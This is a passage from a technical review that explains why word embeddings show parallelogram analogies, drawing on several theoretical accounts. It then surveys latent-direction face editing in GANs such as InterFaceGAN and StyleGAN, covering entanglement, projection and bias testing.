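Some of the model's predictions matched data from Wikipedia. For 1,000 random topic vectors, the sum over the vocabulary mostly stayed within 10 percent of its average. The formula for log p(w) implies that the squared length of a word's vector rises with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and the two had a correlation of 0.75.

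The assumption of isotropy is harder to defend. *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) reports that skip-gram vectors occupy a narrow cone that points away from the context vectors. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) adds that perfect symmetry would make the main eigenvalues of the PMI table identical. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the table varies along each of its main directions, and on real text they differ widely. Arora and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism, because their proof needs only certain measurable properties of the whole set of vectors, and these allow clusters of related words. But the proof still assumes the ratio condition, so their theory explains why equal offsets persist when the fit is only approximate, but not why text produces them.

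### Words that stand in for groups of words

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, took a different starting point. They say that a word paraphrases a group of words if it predicts the same neighbours as the whole group does. King, for example, might paraphrase "man" and "royal" together. Suppose that a set of words R expresses the difference between woman and man, so that man paraphrases woman plus R, and king paraphrases queen plus R. If the vector of a paraphrase is the sum of the vectors in its group, then

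man = woman + R and king = queen + R

Subtracting one equation from the other gives king − man = queen − woman, which is the parallelogram rule. R cancels, so it does not have to consist of real words.

Gittens and colleagues proved that the vectors add up in this way if every word in the vocabulary is equally frequent. In general, finding a paraphrase means solving a set of nonlinear equations. Word frequencies are extremely uneven, and Gittens and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. But they cite earlier experiments in which adding vectors captured combined meanings more accurately when the training procedure made word frequencies more even.

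Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, removed the assumption about frequencies and kept track of the errors instead. They compared the pair queen and man with the pair king and woman, and derived an identity that holds for every word χ:

PMI(queen, χ) = PMI(king, χ) − PMI(man, χ) + PMI(woman, χ) + ρ(χ) + σ(χ) − τ

The last three terms are the errors. The paraphrase error is

ρ(χ) = log [ p(χ | queen, man) / p(χ | king, woman) ]

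and is zero if χ is equally likely near both pairs. The term τ is PMI(king, woman) − PMI(queen, man), so it is zero if the words in one pair attract each other as strongly as the words in the other. The term σ(χ) is the same difference measured only where χ is nearby.

King and woman may therefore co-occur more often than chance predicts, as long as queen and man do so to a similar degree. A sum such as man + royal = king has no second pair to cancel this effect, so the theory implies that analogies should work better than sums. In analogies, the log k term from negative sampling also cancels, because each side of the equation has two words.

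The identity is exact, so the parallelogram rule holds only where the error terms are small. Allen and Hospedales define an analogy so that the paraphrase error must be small, but this doesn't establish how often real analogies meet the definition. They calculated the errors for king and queen from a small corpus, and the total was smallest for queen, as expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence beyond this. The derivation also assumes that compressing full PMI vectors into word2vec's shorter ones preserves their sums. This has been proven for one simple compression method, but not for word2vec itself.

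### How often the words of a pair meet

Ethayarajh and colleagues also worked out what equal offsets would imply about how often particular words appear together. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) p(y | x) ]

which is high when each word makes the other likely. Under their assumptions, it determines the distance between two word vectors:

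λ |x − y|² = α − csPMI(x, y)

where λ is a positive constant and α is another constant. The opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so the rule requires csPMI(king, queen) = csPMI(man, woman) and csPMI(king, man) = csPMI(queen, woman). Allen and Hospedales pointed out that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version of the theorem also requires the four points to lie in one plane, although a crossed, bow-tie shape would still meet these conditions.

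The theorem assumes that the fit is exact, that every word has the same probability of appearing near itself, and that each context vector is the word vector multiplied by one positive number. Mimno and Thompson's result counts against the last assumption, because the word and context vectors they measured pointed in opposite directions.

As evidence, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that across the 14 categories of the Google analogy set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between word pairs (a correlation of −0.70). For common capitals, the variance was 0.35 and accuracy was 95 percent; for currencies, the variance was 4.0 and accuracy was 9 percent. But common capitals also appear with their countries far more often in Wikipedia (a median of about 3,400 times) than currencies do (a median of 19). Rare pairs have noisier counts and less accurate vectors, so frequency could account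 for part of the correlation. In a direct test on random word pairs, csPMI explained only about a quarter of the variation in squared distance.

The theorem restates a geometric fact about word vectors in terms of co-occurrence counts, but it does not explain why king and queen should have the same csPMI as man and woman.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition from a simpler assumption about language. They describe each word by d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or not male, an idea that they take from psychological studies of how people describe things. At first they suppose that every combination of attributes is a word, which gives 2ᵈ words. They then assume that each attribute affects a word's surroundings independently of the others. Let M be the table of co-occurrence ratios before taking the logarithm, so that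 PMI = log M. Then

M(i, j) = p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_d

where the factor P_k depends only on the values of attribute k for words i and j. In the symmetric case, where both values of each attribute are equally common, the factor is 1 + s_k if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s_k if they differ. The strength s_k lies between 0 and 1.

King and queen differ only in gender, so every other factor cancels in p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen). This leaves (1 + s) / (1 − s) if χ is male and the inverse if χ is female, where s is the strength of gender. Man and woman give exactly the same ratio, so the ratio condition holds. The model excludes cases like "Elizabeth", where gender and royalty have a joint effect.

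Korchinski and colleagues choose word embeddings whose dot products are as close as possible to the entries of M. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every word, and multiplying it by M only scales it by a number, its eigenvalue. An embedding with K dimensions uses the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, one for each dimension. A word's coordinate in a dimension is its value in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

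In this model, M is the Kronecker product of the attributes' small tables. Multiplying each entry of the first attribute's table by the whole table for the next attribute, and repeating this until all the attributes are included, gives M. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M are products of those of the small tables. In the symmetric case, each small table has one constant eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2, and one that contrasts yes with no, with eigenvalue 2s.

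### A worked example

Take two symmetric attributes, royal with strength 0.5 and male with strength 0.3. The numbers below are a calculation made here from the model's formulas and do not come from the paper. The entries of M are 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95 for any word with itself, 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 for king with queen, 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 for king with man and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for king with woman. The eigenvalues are 2 × 2 = 4, 1 × 2 = 2, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. They give these coordinates:

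| Word | Constant (4) | Royal (2) | Male (1.2) | Royal × male (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0.707 | 0.548 | 0.387 |
| queen | 1 | 0.707 | −0.548 | −0.387 |
| man | 1 | −0.707 | 0.548 | −0.387 |
| woman | 1 | −0.707 | −0.548 | 0.387 |
| king − man + woman | 1 | 0.707 | −0.548 | 1.162 |

With the top two eigenvectors, king and queen have the same coordinates because the embedding does not represent gender. With three, king − man + woman equals queen exactly. This equality fails when the fourth eigenvector is added, because its pattern is the product of the two attributes, positive for king and woman and negative for queen and man. The fourth coordinate of king − man + woman is 1.162, while queen's is −0.387. The result lies 1.55 from queen but only 1.34 from king, so a nearest-word search would return king unless it excluded the input words.

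The failure depends on the strengths. With all four eigenvectors, the point is closer to queen than to king only if the strength of royal is below one third.

Taking the logarithm solves the problem because it turns products into sums:

log M(i, j) = log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_d

The product pattern disappears in log M. In the example, its eigenvalue is log 1.95 − log 1.05 − log 0.65 + log 0.35, which is zero because 1.95 × 0.35 = 1.05 × 0.65. Only the constant and the two attributes remain, and the constant cancels in every offset, so the parallelogram rule holds exactly, however strong the attributes are.

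### More attributes, noise and real text

With more attributes, M causes errors even in embeddings with few dimensions. In the symmetric case, an attribute's eigenvalue is proportional to its strength, and the eigenvalue of a product of two attributes is proportional to the product of their strengths. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product of the first two (0.72) enters the embedding before the third attribute. Korchinski and colleagues simulated eight attributes. With log M, accuracy was 100 percent once the embedding had at least eight dimensions. With M, accuracy was good only when all the attributes had similar strengths and the embedding included complete groups of eigenvectors, such as those for all eight attributes. When strengths varied widely, accuracy with M declined as they added dimensions.

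Real counts are noisy, and most combinations of attributes have no word. Korchinski and colleagues show that the pattern can persist despite either problem. If every entry of log M has an independent random error, the eigenvalues of the attributes grow like 2ᵈ, while those of the noise grow only like the square root of 2ᵈ. With 20 attributes, these factors are roughly a million and a thousand. Embeddings with very many dimensions eventually include the noise, and accuracy then falls. In another simulation, the researchers kept only 15 percent of the 4,096 words that 12 attributes can form and added noise to the counts. The arithmetic still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions.

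They also built embeddings from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google set. As predicted, log M gave higher accuracy than M, and its accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions. The eigenvalues of M were spread widely, as in the model when strengths vary a lot.

This agreement is qualitative, since Korchinski and colleagues did not assign attributes to real words or predict which relations would work best. The noiseless model also predicts perfectly parallel offsets, whereas Fournier and colleagues measured average cosines below 0.3. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model ignores two further complications: words like "bank" have several meanings, and some attributes only make sense within others, although an extension allows a third, neutral value for words to which an attribute does not apply.

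### Removing the defining pairs

In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos tested whether the gender offset comes from sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as king and queen, man and woman, or actor and actress. Korchinski and colleagues report that embeddings trained on text with those sentences removed still gave king − queen + woman = man.

Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on their Wikipedia table. For each type of analogy, they set the co-occurrences of the matching pairs to zero, and accuracy barely fell. In their model, this happens because the evidence that king is male comes from its co-occurrence with every word that has a gender, not just queen. With eight attributes, the model's table has 65,536 entries, and only 256 of them are for pairs that differ in gender alone, so changing those entries has little effect on the main eigenvectors.

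This result fits the ratio condition well, because for any one analogy the condition concerns thousands of neighbouring words and the removal affects only a few of them. It is harder to reconcile with the csPMI theorem, in which the distance between king and queen depends on how often those two words appear together. The result does not strictly contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the vectors reproduce every count exactly and short embeddings do not. But it suggests that the pair's own co-occurrence does not keep the offsets parallel in practice.

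### Next-word prediction

Modern language models compute a vector f for the text so far, rather than factorising a table of counts. Each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, has its own vector g, and its probability is proportional to exp(f · g). This resembles the model of Arora and colleagues, with the text so far in place of the drifting topic.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) examines when token vectors would have parallel offsets. Like Korchinski and colleagues, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues represent each token as a list of yes-or-no concepts. A text settles some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so both "king" and "queen" are possible.

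Jiang and colleagues' first theorem relies on a version of the ratio condition. It assumes that the odds between two tokens that differ only in gender are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The offsets king − queen and man − woman are then parallel, apart from components that these contexts do not determine. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for language in general.

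They therefore also studied gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If a text makes clear that the person is a man, the probability of "queen" relative to "king" should be zero. An exponential can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps lengthening the offset king − queen. As the offset grows, its direction approaches the one that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends only on the contexts, so man − woman approaches it too.

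The proof covers a simplified part of training, with one concept, two contexts and fixed context vectors. Another theorem lets the context vectors change too, but assumes that all vectors start with equal length and at right angles to each other. Both theorems establish a common direction but not a common length, so they support the weaker regularity that Ri and colleagues proposed for word embeddings.

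In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between offsets for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though the concepts depended on each other in random ways. In Llama-2, offsets for the same concept were partly aligned, but less than in the simulations, and offsets for different concepts were almost at right angles. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

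### Text-to-image models

Concept Algebra, the picture-editing method of Wang and colleagues, rests on a derivation for image generators. These generators start from random noise and improve the picture in small steps. At each step, the model estimates the score, which is the direction in which to change the picture y so that it fits the prompt x better:

s(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to each number in the picture. Wang and colleagues treat this score as the vector that represents the prompt.

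They assume that a picture consists of separate parts, each of which depends on only one concept, plus a remainder that depends on none. The probability of the picture is then a product with one factor per concept. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, as it did for log M, so the score, which is the slope of the logarithm, is also a sum. Once we subtract the score of a fixed baseline, each concept contributes its own term. Replacing "male" with "female" therefore changes the score by the same vector for a mathematician as for a nurse, as in the parallelogram rule.

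Wang and colleagues edit a picture by first finding the directions that belong to a concept. For sex, they subtract the score for "a man" from the score for "a woman". They then replace the part of the original score that lies along these directions with the matching part of a new prompt's score. A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 directions. Ten people compared the results for 49 unlikely combinations of content and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They consistently preferred this method, called Concept Algebra, to ordinary prompting and to an earlier method that adds the score for the style without isolating its directions.

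The derivation requires that the model has learned the true distribution of pictures and that the prompts differ only in the chosen concept. It also requires separable concepts, which is why the method failed for the sex of deer and humans. The score depends on the current picture, so the concept has no single fixed direction, and the program has to recompute its directions at every step.

All these derivations concern models that learn to reproduce probabilities found in their training data. A policy trained on reward learns which actions lead to reward, and it may have no frequencies or fixed correct answers to match. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that its activations will have equal or even parallel offsets.

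## Editing faces with directions taken from examples

Word arithmetic ends with a search for the nearest word, but a face generator turns any vector it receives into a picture. Researchers can therefore add a direction and see how the picture changes. This tests the causal claim as well as the geometric one, although the first tests used only a few pictures.

### From random numbers to a face

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called a code and written z, into a picture. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given picture is a real photograph rather than a generated one. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to separate the two kinds of picture better, and the generator's weights to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. After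 many rounds, most random codes produce a plausible face.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a design that made image GANs much more stable to train. Its generator spreads 100 random numbers over a small grid, which further layers enlarge into a 64-by-64-pixel picture. Radford and his colleagues trained one on about 350,000 faces cropped from web images, without labels for smiles or glasses.

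A plain GAN turns codes into pictures but cannot find the code for a given photograph. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does both, using an encoder that maps a picture to a code and a decoder that maps the code back to a picture. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, while a penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution so that random codes also decode into plausible pictures. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, partly because they compare pictures pixel by pixel. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) therefore combined the two designs in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. They used one network as both decoder and generator, and measured reconstruction error as the difference between the discriminator's activations for the original and for the reconstruction.

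Editing faces with vectors predates both designs. Blanz and Vetter (1999), in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces*, represented a set of three-dimensional face models as vectors of shape and texture, and made new faces from weighted sums of them. Their program learned attributes such as body weight and expression from faces that a user had rated, and could then make the person in a photograph look heavier or smile. Their model was linear by construction, but a GAN has many nonlinear layers between the code and the picture, so its design doesn't guarantee that the same step will have the same effect on every face.

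### Smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

Radford and colleagues applied the arithmetic used on word vectors to faces. They averaged the codes of three generated pictures each of smiling women, neutral women and neutral men, then computed smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man. The generator drew a smiling man from the resulting code. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains that man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses similarly gave a woman with glasses. The same arithmetic on pixels produced only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

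The results were unstable when Radford and colleagues used one face per group instead of three. Part of the reason may be the length of the resulting code. If each entry of a random code has variance v, adding and subtracting three independent codes gives entries with variance 3v, so the result is about 1.7 times as long as the codes the generator received in training. Averaging three codes in each group first reduces the variance to v/3, and combining the three averages brings it back to v. Averaging also weakens accidental features of the individual faces, such as hair colour.

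*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) described a similar problem with lengths. In 100 dimensions, random codes from a standard normal distribution nearly all have a length close to 10, but the point halfway between two of them has a length of about 7. Pictures from such midpoints were visibly worse, so White moved between codes along an arc instead of a straight line.

For each equation, Radford and colleagues displayed one picture generated from the computed code and eight from versions of that code with a little random noise added. These pictures show that the arithmetic can work in a generator trained without labels, but not how often it works, because readers don't see the failures or know how many examples the researchers tried. The pictures also don't measure side effects. A smiling man whose hair had changed too would still look like a success, and there was no single original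 to compare him with because the code for "neutral man" was an average of three men.

Radford and colleagues' "turn" vector is stronger evidence because it worked on faces that had played no part in finding it. They made it from averaged codes of faces looking left and right, and adding it to random faces reliably changed their pose. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile equation on PGGAN, a later and better generator, and did the same for curly brown hair, but its evidence was again a display of pictures. In one comparison, White used the first three images of the validation set, which made it harder to pick favorable examples.

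### Attribute vectors and unbalanced photographs

With an encoder, researchers can use labelled photographs instead of hand-picked generated faces. Larsen and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. They trained their network without the labels, encoded the photographs and computed an attribute vector for each label:

v = mean code with the attribute − mean code without it

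Contrastive steering later applied the same formula to activations. When Larsen and colleagues added the vector for bangs to a face and decoded the result, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the old, so one fixed vector could produce a change suited to each face. But the vector for "male" also tended to add a moustache, because the two often appear together in the photographs.

White ran into the same problem with a smile vector, which powered an online service that added and removed smiles. Removing a smile also made faces look more male. In CelebA, 17 percent of the photographs show smiling men, 25 percent unsmiling men, 31 percent smiling women and 27 percent unsmiling women. (White's text says that 42 percent of the men and 58 percent of the women smile, but the table implies 40 and 53 percent.) Men therefore make up 35 percent of the smiling group and 48 percent of the other.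 If the effects of smiling and sex on the code simply add up, the difference between the means is

v = smile + (0.35 − 0.48) × male = smile − 0.13 × male

and subtracting v adds 0.13 of the male direction. White duplicated photographs until the groups were balanced, which makes the second term zero, and the side effect disappeared.

That correlation came from the choice of photographs, but balancing also works for correlations with a physical cause. Three quarters of the smiling people in CelebA have their mouths open, compared with 23 percent of those not smiling. After balancing, White could control smiles and open mouths separately. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balanced its attribute vectors for both smiling and sex before using them to test a smile classifier for bias.

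Balancing requires a label for the unwanted property. White's vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA had no label for brightness, so White blurred a large set of photographs with a filter and took the difference between the mean latent vectors of the original and blurred sets. The new vector removed blur without brightening the picture.

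White also used attribute vectors as linear probes, taking the dot product of each vector with a photograph's code. Average accuracy over the 40 attributes was 86 percent for a VAE and 84 percent for a GAN with an encoder, close to the 87 percent of the best network trained with labels. These averages overstate how well the probes detect attributes, since a probe for a rare attribute such as baldness could score well by always predicting its absence. For smiling, which about half the photographs show, the VAE's vector was 87 percent accurate but the GAN's only 68 percent. Yet White showed faces from the same GAN whose expressions changed as their codes moved along its smile vector. A vector can therefore be useful for editing even if it is a mediocre probe, although errors by the GAN's encoder may have lowered this vector's accuracy.

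### InterFaceGAN

In the late 2010s, researchers began to measure the effects of directions on thousands of faces. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called InterFaceGAN, and *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis. The method starts from random codes and labels the faces they produce, so it needs no encoder.

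The researchers first sampled 500,000 codes of 512 numbers each and generated a face from each code. A classifier trained on CelebA scored the faces for smiling, age, gender and glasses. It also located the eyes, nose and mouth, and the researchers used those positions to compute whether the head was turned left or right. They needed so many faces partly because PGGAN rarely generates faces with glasses.

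For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, since the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70 percent of these codes. An SVM is a linear probe that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The direction for the attribute is the boundary's normal n, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. The method assumes that the attribute's score rises in proportion to the distance from the boundary:

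score(z) = λ (n · z)

where λ is a positive constant. To edit a face, the program moves its code along the normal,

z′ = z + αn

which should raise the score by λα, because n · n = 1. A negative α removes the attribute. The last step is to generate the new face and score it again.

The table shows how accurately the boundaries in PGGAN classified 6,000 held-out codes with extreme scores and, separately, the 480,000 codes that remained after removing the 20,000 extreme ones.

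| Attribute | Extreme scores | All other codes |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The results in the first column look better because they leave out all the difficult cases. Some of the errors in the second column may come from the classifier, as Shen and colleagues point out. But 80 percent for glasses is not impressive when few faces have glasses, because always predicting "no glasses" might do better.

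The edits worked for all five attributes. Although the SVM learned only to distinguish left from right, moving along the pose direction turned heads gradually, even to near-profile views that were rare in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and found a "quality" direction; moving along it repaired some of the flaws.

### The spaces Z and W

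PGGAN feeds the random code z straight into its first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which first sends z through a separate network of eight layers. This network outputs a second vector w, also with 512 numbers, which controls every layer of the generator by rescaling and shifting its activations. The space of random codes is called Z, and the space of these intermediate vectors is called W.

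Karras and colleagues argue that some entanglement in Z is unavoidable. Suppose faces vary in masculinity and hair length, and the training photographs include no long-haired men. Random codes fill Z without gaps, and each must produce a face that could have come from the photographs, so no region of Z can produce long-haired men. The map from Z to faces therefore has to bend around the missing combination. A straight path that starts at a short-haired man and lengthens his hair may end at a woman.

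The vectors in W do not have to follow any fixed distribution, so the eight layers can leave a gap where the long-haired men would be and straighten the rest of the space. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour this, because it should be easier to generate realistic faces from properties that vary separately.

Shen and colleagues' measurements mostly support this. Linear boundaries separated the attributes better in W than in Z. Small edits looked similar in both spaces. With larger edits in Z, turning the head could change the skin colour, and ageing a face could change its shape and hair length. The next table gives the average rise in the edited attribute's score in W, followed by the change in identity in PGGAN and in both spaces of StyleGAN. Shen and colleagues measured the change in identity by comparing a face recognition network's output vectors for the face before and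 after the edit. A change of 0 means the vectors were the same, and higher values mean less similar faces.

| Attribute | Score change in W | Identity change, PGGAN | Identity change, StyleGAN Z | Identity change, StyleGAN W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Glasses | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

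Editing in W preserved identity better than editing in Z for every attribute except pose. Smiling affected identity least in all three columns. Gender affected it most in PGGAN and Z, while pose affected it most in W. These numbers partly reflect the recognition network, since glasses and unusual poses make people harder to recognise in real photographs too.

Because w enters every layer, Shen and colleagues could also apply an edit to only some of StyleGAN's 18 layers. Changing just the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, nearly as much as changing all 18, while pose depended mostly on the first two. Changing the last ten layers, which control texture and colour, had almost no effect on any of the five attributes.

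### Entanglement and projection

The directions in PGGAN were not independent. The cosine between the age and glasses directions was 0.38, between age and gender 0.49, and between gender and glasses 0.52. The pose and smile directions were almost at right angles to all the others.

Shen and colleagues' linear model predicts that the correlation between two scores across random faces equals the cosine of the angle between their directions, if scores are proportional to n · z and the codes come from a standard normal distribution. The measured correlations were 0.35 for age and glasses, 0.42 for age and gender, and 0.47 for gender and glasses, all slightly below the cosines. The training photographs had similar correlations, since older men in them were more likely to wear glasses. The generator therefore reproduced this kind of entanglement from its data.

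Making PGGAN's faces older barely changed the score for glasses, whereas adding glasses raised the score for age considerably. The cosine between the two directions doesn't reflect this difference, because it is the same whichever comes first.

To change one attribute without the other, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of the first direction that lies along the second:

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

This operation is known as projection. Take two dimensions, with glasses along n₂ = (1, 0) and age along n₁ = (0.38, 0.925), so that the cosine is 0.38. A step of length 2 along n₁ changes the code by (0.76, 1.85) and moves it 0.76 towards glasses. The projected direction is

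(0.38, 0.925) − 0.38 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.925)

and a step along it leaves the first number unchanged. Since this direction is no longer parallel to n₁, the step has to be about 8 percent longer to have the same effect on age. The cost grows as the directions get closer. With a cosine of 0.9, the step would have to be 2.3 times as long.

In PGGAN, making a woman's face look older also tended to make it look male, and projecting out the gender direction prevented this. Projection can also hold several attributes fixed at once. Shen and colleagues added glasses without changing age or gender, although in one example the hair then blended into the background.

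Projection failed in W because the fitted directions there were already almost at right angles, so subtracting the overlap changed almost nothing. Faces still acquired glasses as they aged, which Shen and colleagues describe as an "eyeglasses-included age direction". Under the linear model, this could not happen, because a step at right angles to the glasses direction leaves the glasses score unchanged. Either the fitted boundary was inaccurate or the presence of glasses depends on w in a way that no flat boundary can describe. In the longer paper, Shen and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear classifier might help.

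### Directions that depend on the face

In *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, Han, Yang and Fu (2021) started from the same failure. They saw two possible causes: older people in StyleGAN's training photographs often wear glasses, and one fixed direction per attribute may be too crude to work for every face.

They therefore computed a separate direction for each face. The generator and an attribute classifier together form one function, from code to picture to score. Its gradient at z lists how much the score would change if each number in the code rose slightly, which gives the direction of steepest increase for that particular face. Han and colleagues scaled this to length 1 and mixed it with the fixed InterFaceGAN direction:

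d̂(z) = λ d + (1 − λ) d(z)

Here d is the fixed direction, d(z) is the direction for the individual face and λ sets the balance between them. The method computes one such mixture for the attribute to change and another, with its own λ, for the attribute to protect, then removes the first mixture's component along the second. It takes a step of length 0.1 in the resulting direction and repeats the calculation at the new code.

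Settings were compared by counting, at each stage of the edit, how many faces had acquired the target attribute and how many had kept the protected one. The area under the resulting curve would be 1 for a perfect method. Fixed directions for both attributes scored 0.866, and purely individual directions scored 0.839. The best mixture scored 0.903, with a target direction that was three-quarters fixed and a protected-attribute direction that was entirely individual. Making the target direction completely fixed lowered the score only to 0.900. A single direction is thus good enough for making faces older, but the direction to avoid, such as the one that adds glasses, varies from face to face.

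Han and colleagues also averaged the individual directions over many random faces. The average direction edited faces about as well as the SVM's normal, which suggests that a fixed attribute direction summarises many slightly different local ones.

In a user study, 100 people marked the edited faces that looked natural, had the intended change and kept the protected attribute. They marked 70 percent of the new method's results and 62 percent of InterFaceGAN's. The gap was wider for changing gender while keeping the expression, 76 percent against 52 percent. The new method cannot handle attributes with more than two values, such as hairstyle.

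### Large steps and real photographs

Every fixed direction stops working if the step is large enough. In Shen and colleagues' gender edits, faces near the boundary changed as intended, but faces further away no longer looked like the same person. Shen and colleagues put the limit at a distance of about 5.

The limit makes sense for codes drawn from a standard normal distribution, because the distance n · z then also follows a standard normal distribution. About 95 percent of codes lie within 2 of any boundary and fewer than one in a million lie beyond 5, so the generator was trained on almost no codes that far out. These codes are unusual in how far they lie in one direction, not in their length. A typical code has a length of about 22.6, and moving it 5 units away from the boundary increases this only to about 23.2.

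Shen and colleagues argue that this does not undermine their account of the latent space, because random sampling would never produce such faces. That is a fair defence of the directions as a description of ordinary faces. But how far the directions remain accurate matters more for editing, and they concede that their linear assumption may fail over long distances.

Editing real photographs adds another source of error, because with a GAN that has no encoder, one first has to find a code that reproduces the photograph. PGGAN's reconstructions were often poor, and an East Asian face could come out looking Western. StyleGAN's were much better when Shen and colleagues searched for a separate w for each layer, which took about three minutes per image. Han and colleagues found that edits of real photographs were still slightly worse than edits of generated faces.

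### Dependence on the classifier

InterFaceGAN uses a classifier's scores both to find a direction and to judge whether the direction works. If the classifier treated lipstick as evidence that a face is female, the gender direction would probably add lipstick, and the edit would be scored as a success. The method also cannot find a direction for an attribute without a classifier for it.

Han and colleagues trained one set of classifiers to compute directions and a larger set to evaluate the edits. This guards against edits that work only because of one network's quirks. But both sets were trained on CelebA and could share any bias in its photographs and labels, so the user study is a more independent check.

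Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues avoided classifiers for this reason in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They had people rate random faces from StyleGAN2, an improved version of StyleGAN, and fitted directions to the ratings. They used these directions to generate grids of matched faces, for example with hair length varying along one side and skin tone along the other. Even projected directions changed other attributes somewhat, so they also had people rate the finished grids, then used those ratings to measure the unwanted changes and adjust for them.

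Balakrishnan and colleagues used the grids to test two programs that classify gender from photographs. An earlier study of such programs had used portraits of members of parliament and found the most errors for dark-skinned women. But hardly any of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so the effects of skin colour and hair length were hard to separate. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found biases related to gender and skin colour when they used ordinary photographs, but on the matched faces the errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair rather than skin colour.

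### What later work changed

Most of these results are from 2015 to 2021, when GANs were the leading face generators. Researchers have since applied the same methods to newer models, including diffusion models, and now need fewer examples. *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models* (2025) computes a direction from at most ten pairs of synthetic images and adds it to w in a generator that can show a face from several angles.

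The same work calls the latent space of such generators "highly entangled", and *LatRef-Diff* (2026) still lists unintended changes to other attributes as a weakness of latent directions. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), adding bangs to a man's face with an earlier method also gave him make-up and changed his identity. Restricting the edit to fewer entries of the latent vector reduced both side effects in the examples shown.

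*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) chooses more carefully what to hold fixed when editing movements of individual facial muscles, such as those that raise the inner eyebrows. It fits linear predictors that account for the other muscle movements, then uses projection to remove further unwanted attributes. The predictors do not control for consequences of the movement, such as looking surprised. Controlling for surprise would create a correlation that isn't there in general, since among faces that look equally surprised, those with lower eyebrows will tend to have wider eyes or a more open mouth. According to the paper, projection can weaken the intended edit when two attributes really overlap.

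*Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) compared the two standard ways of finding a direction, mean differences and SVM normals, for vectors that represent a person's identity in a text-to-image model. For large edits, the SVM may rely on the few entries that best separate the two groups and neglect others that the attribute also affects. In Z, the two methods should give nearly the same direction, because random codes vary equally in all directions. When the entries of the vectors are correlated, the direction that best separates two groups can differ from the line between their means.

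## Face directions found without labels, and newer generators

InterFaceGAN's directions may get their meaning from the classifier that supplied the labels. Other methods find directions using only the generator, without labels, and a person then looks at what each one changes. If one of these directions rotates the head and changes nothing else, that effect did not come from labels.

### GANSpace

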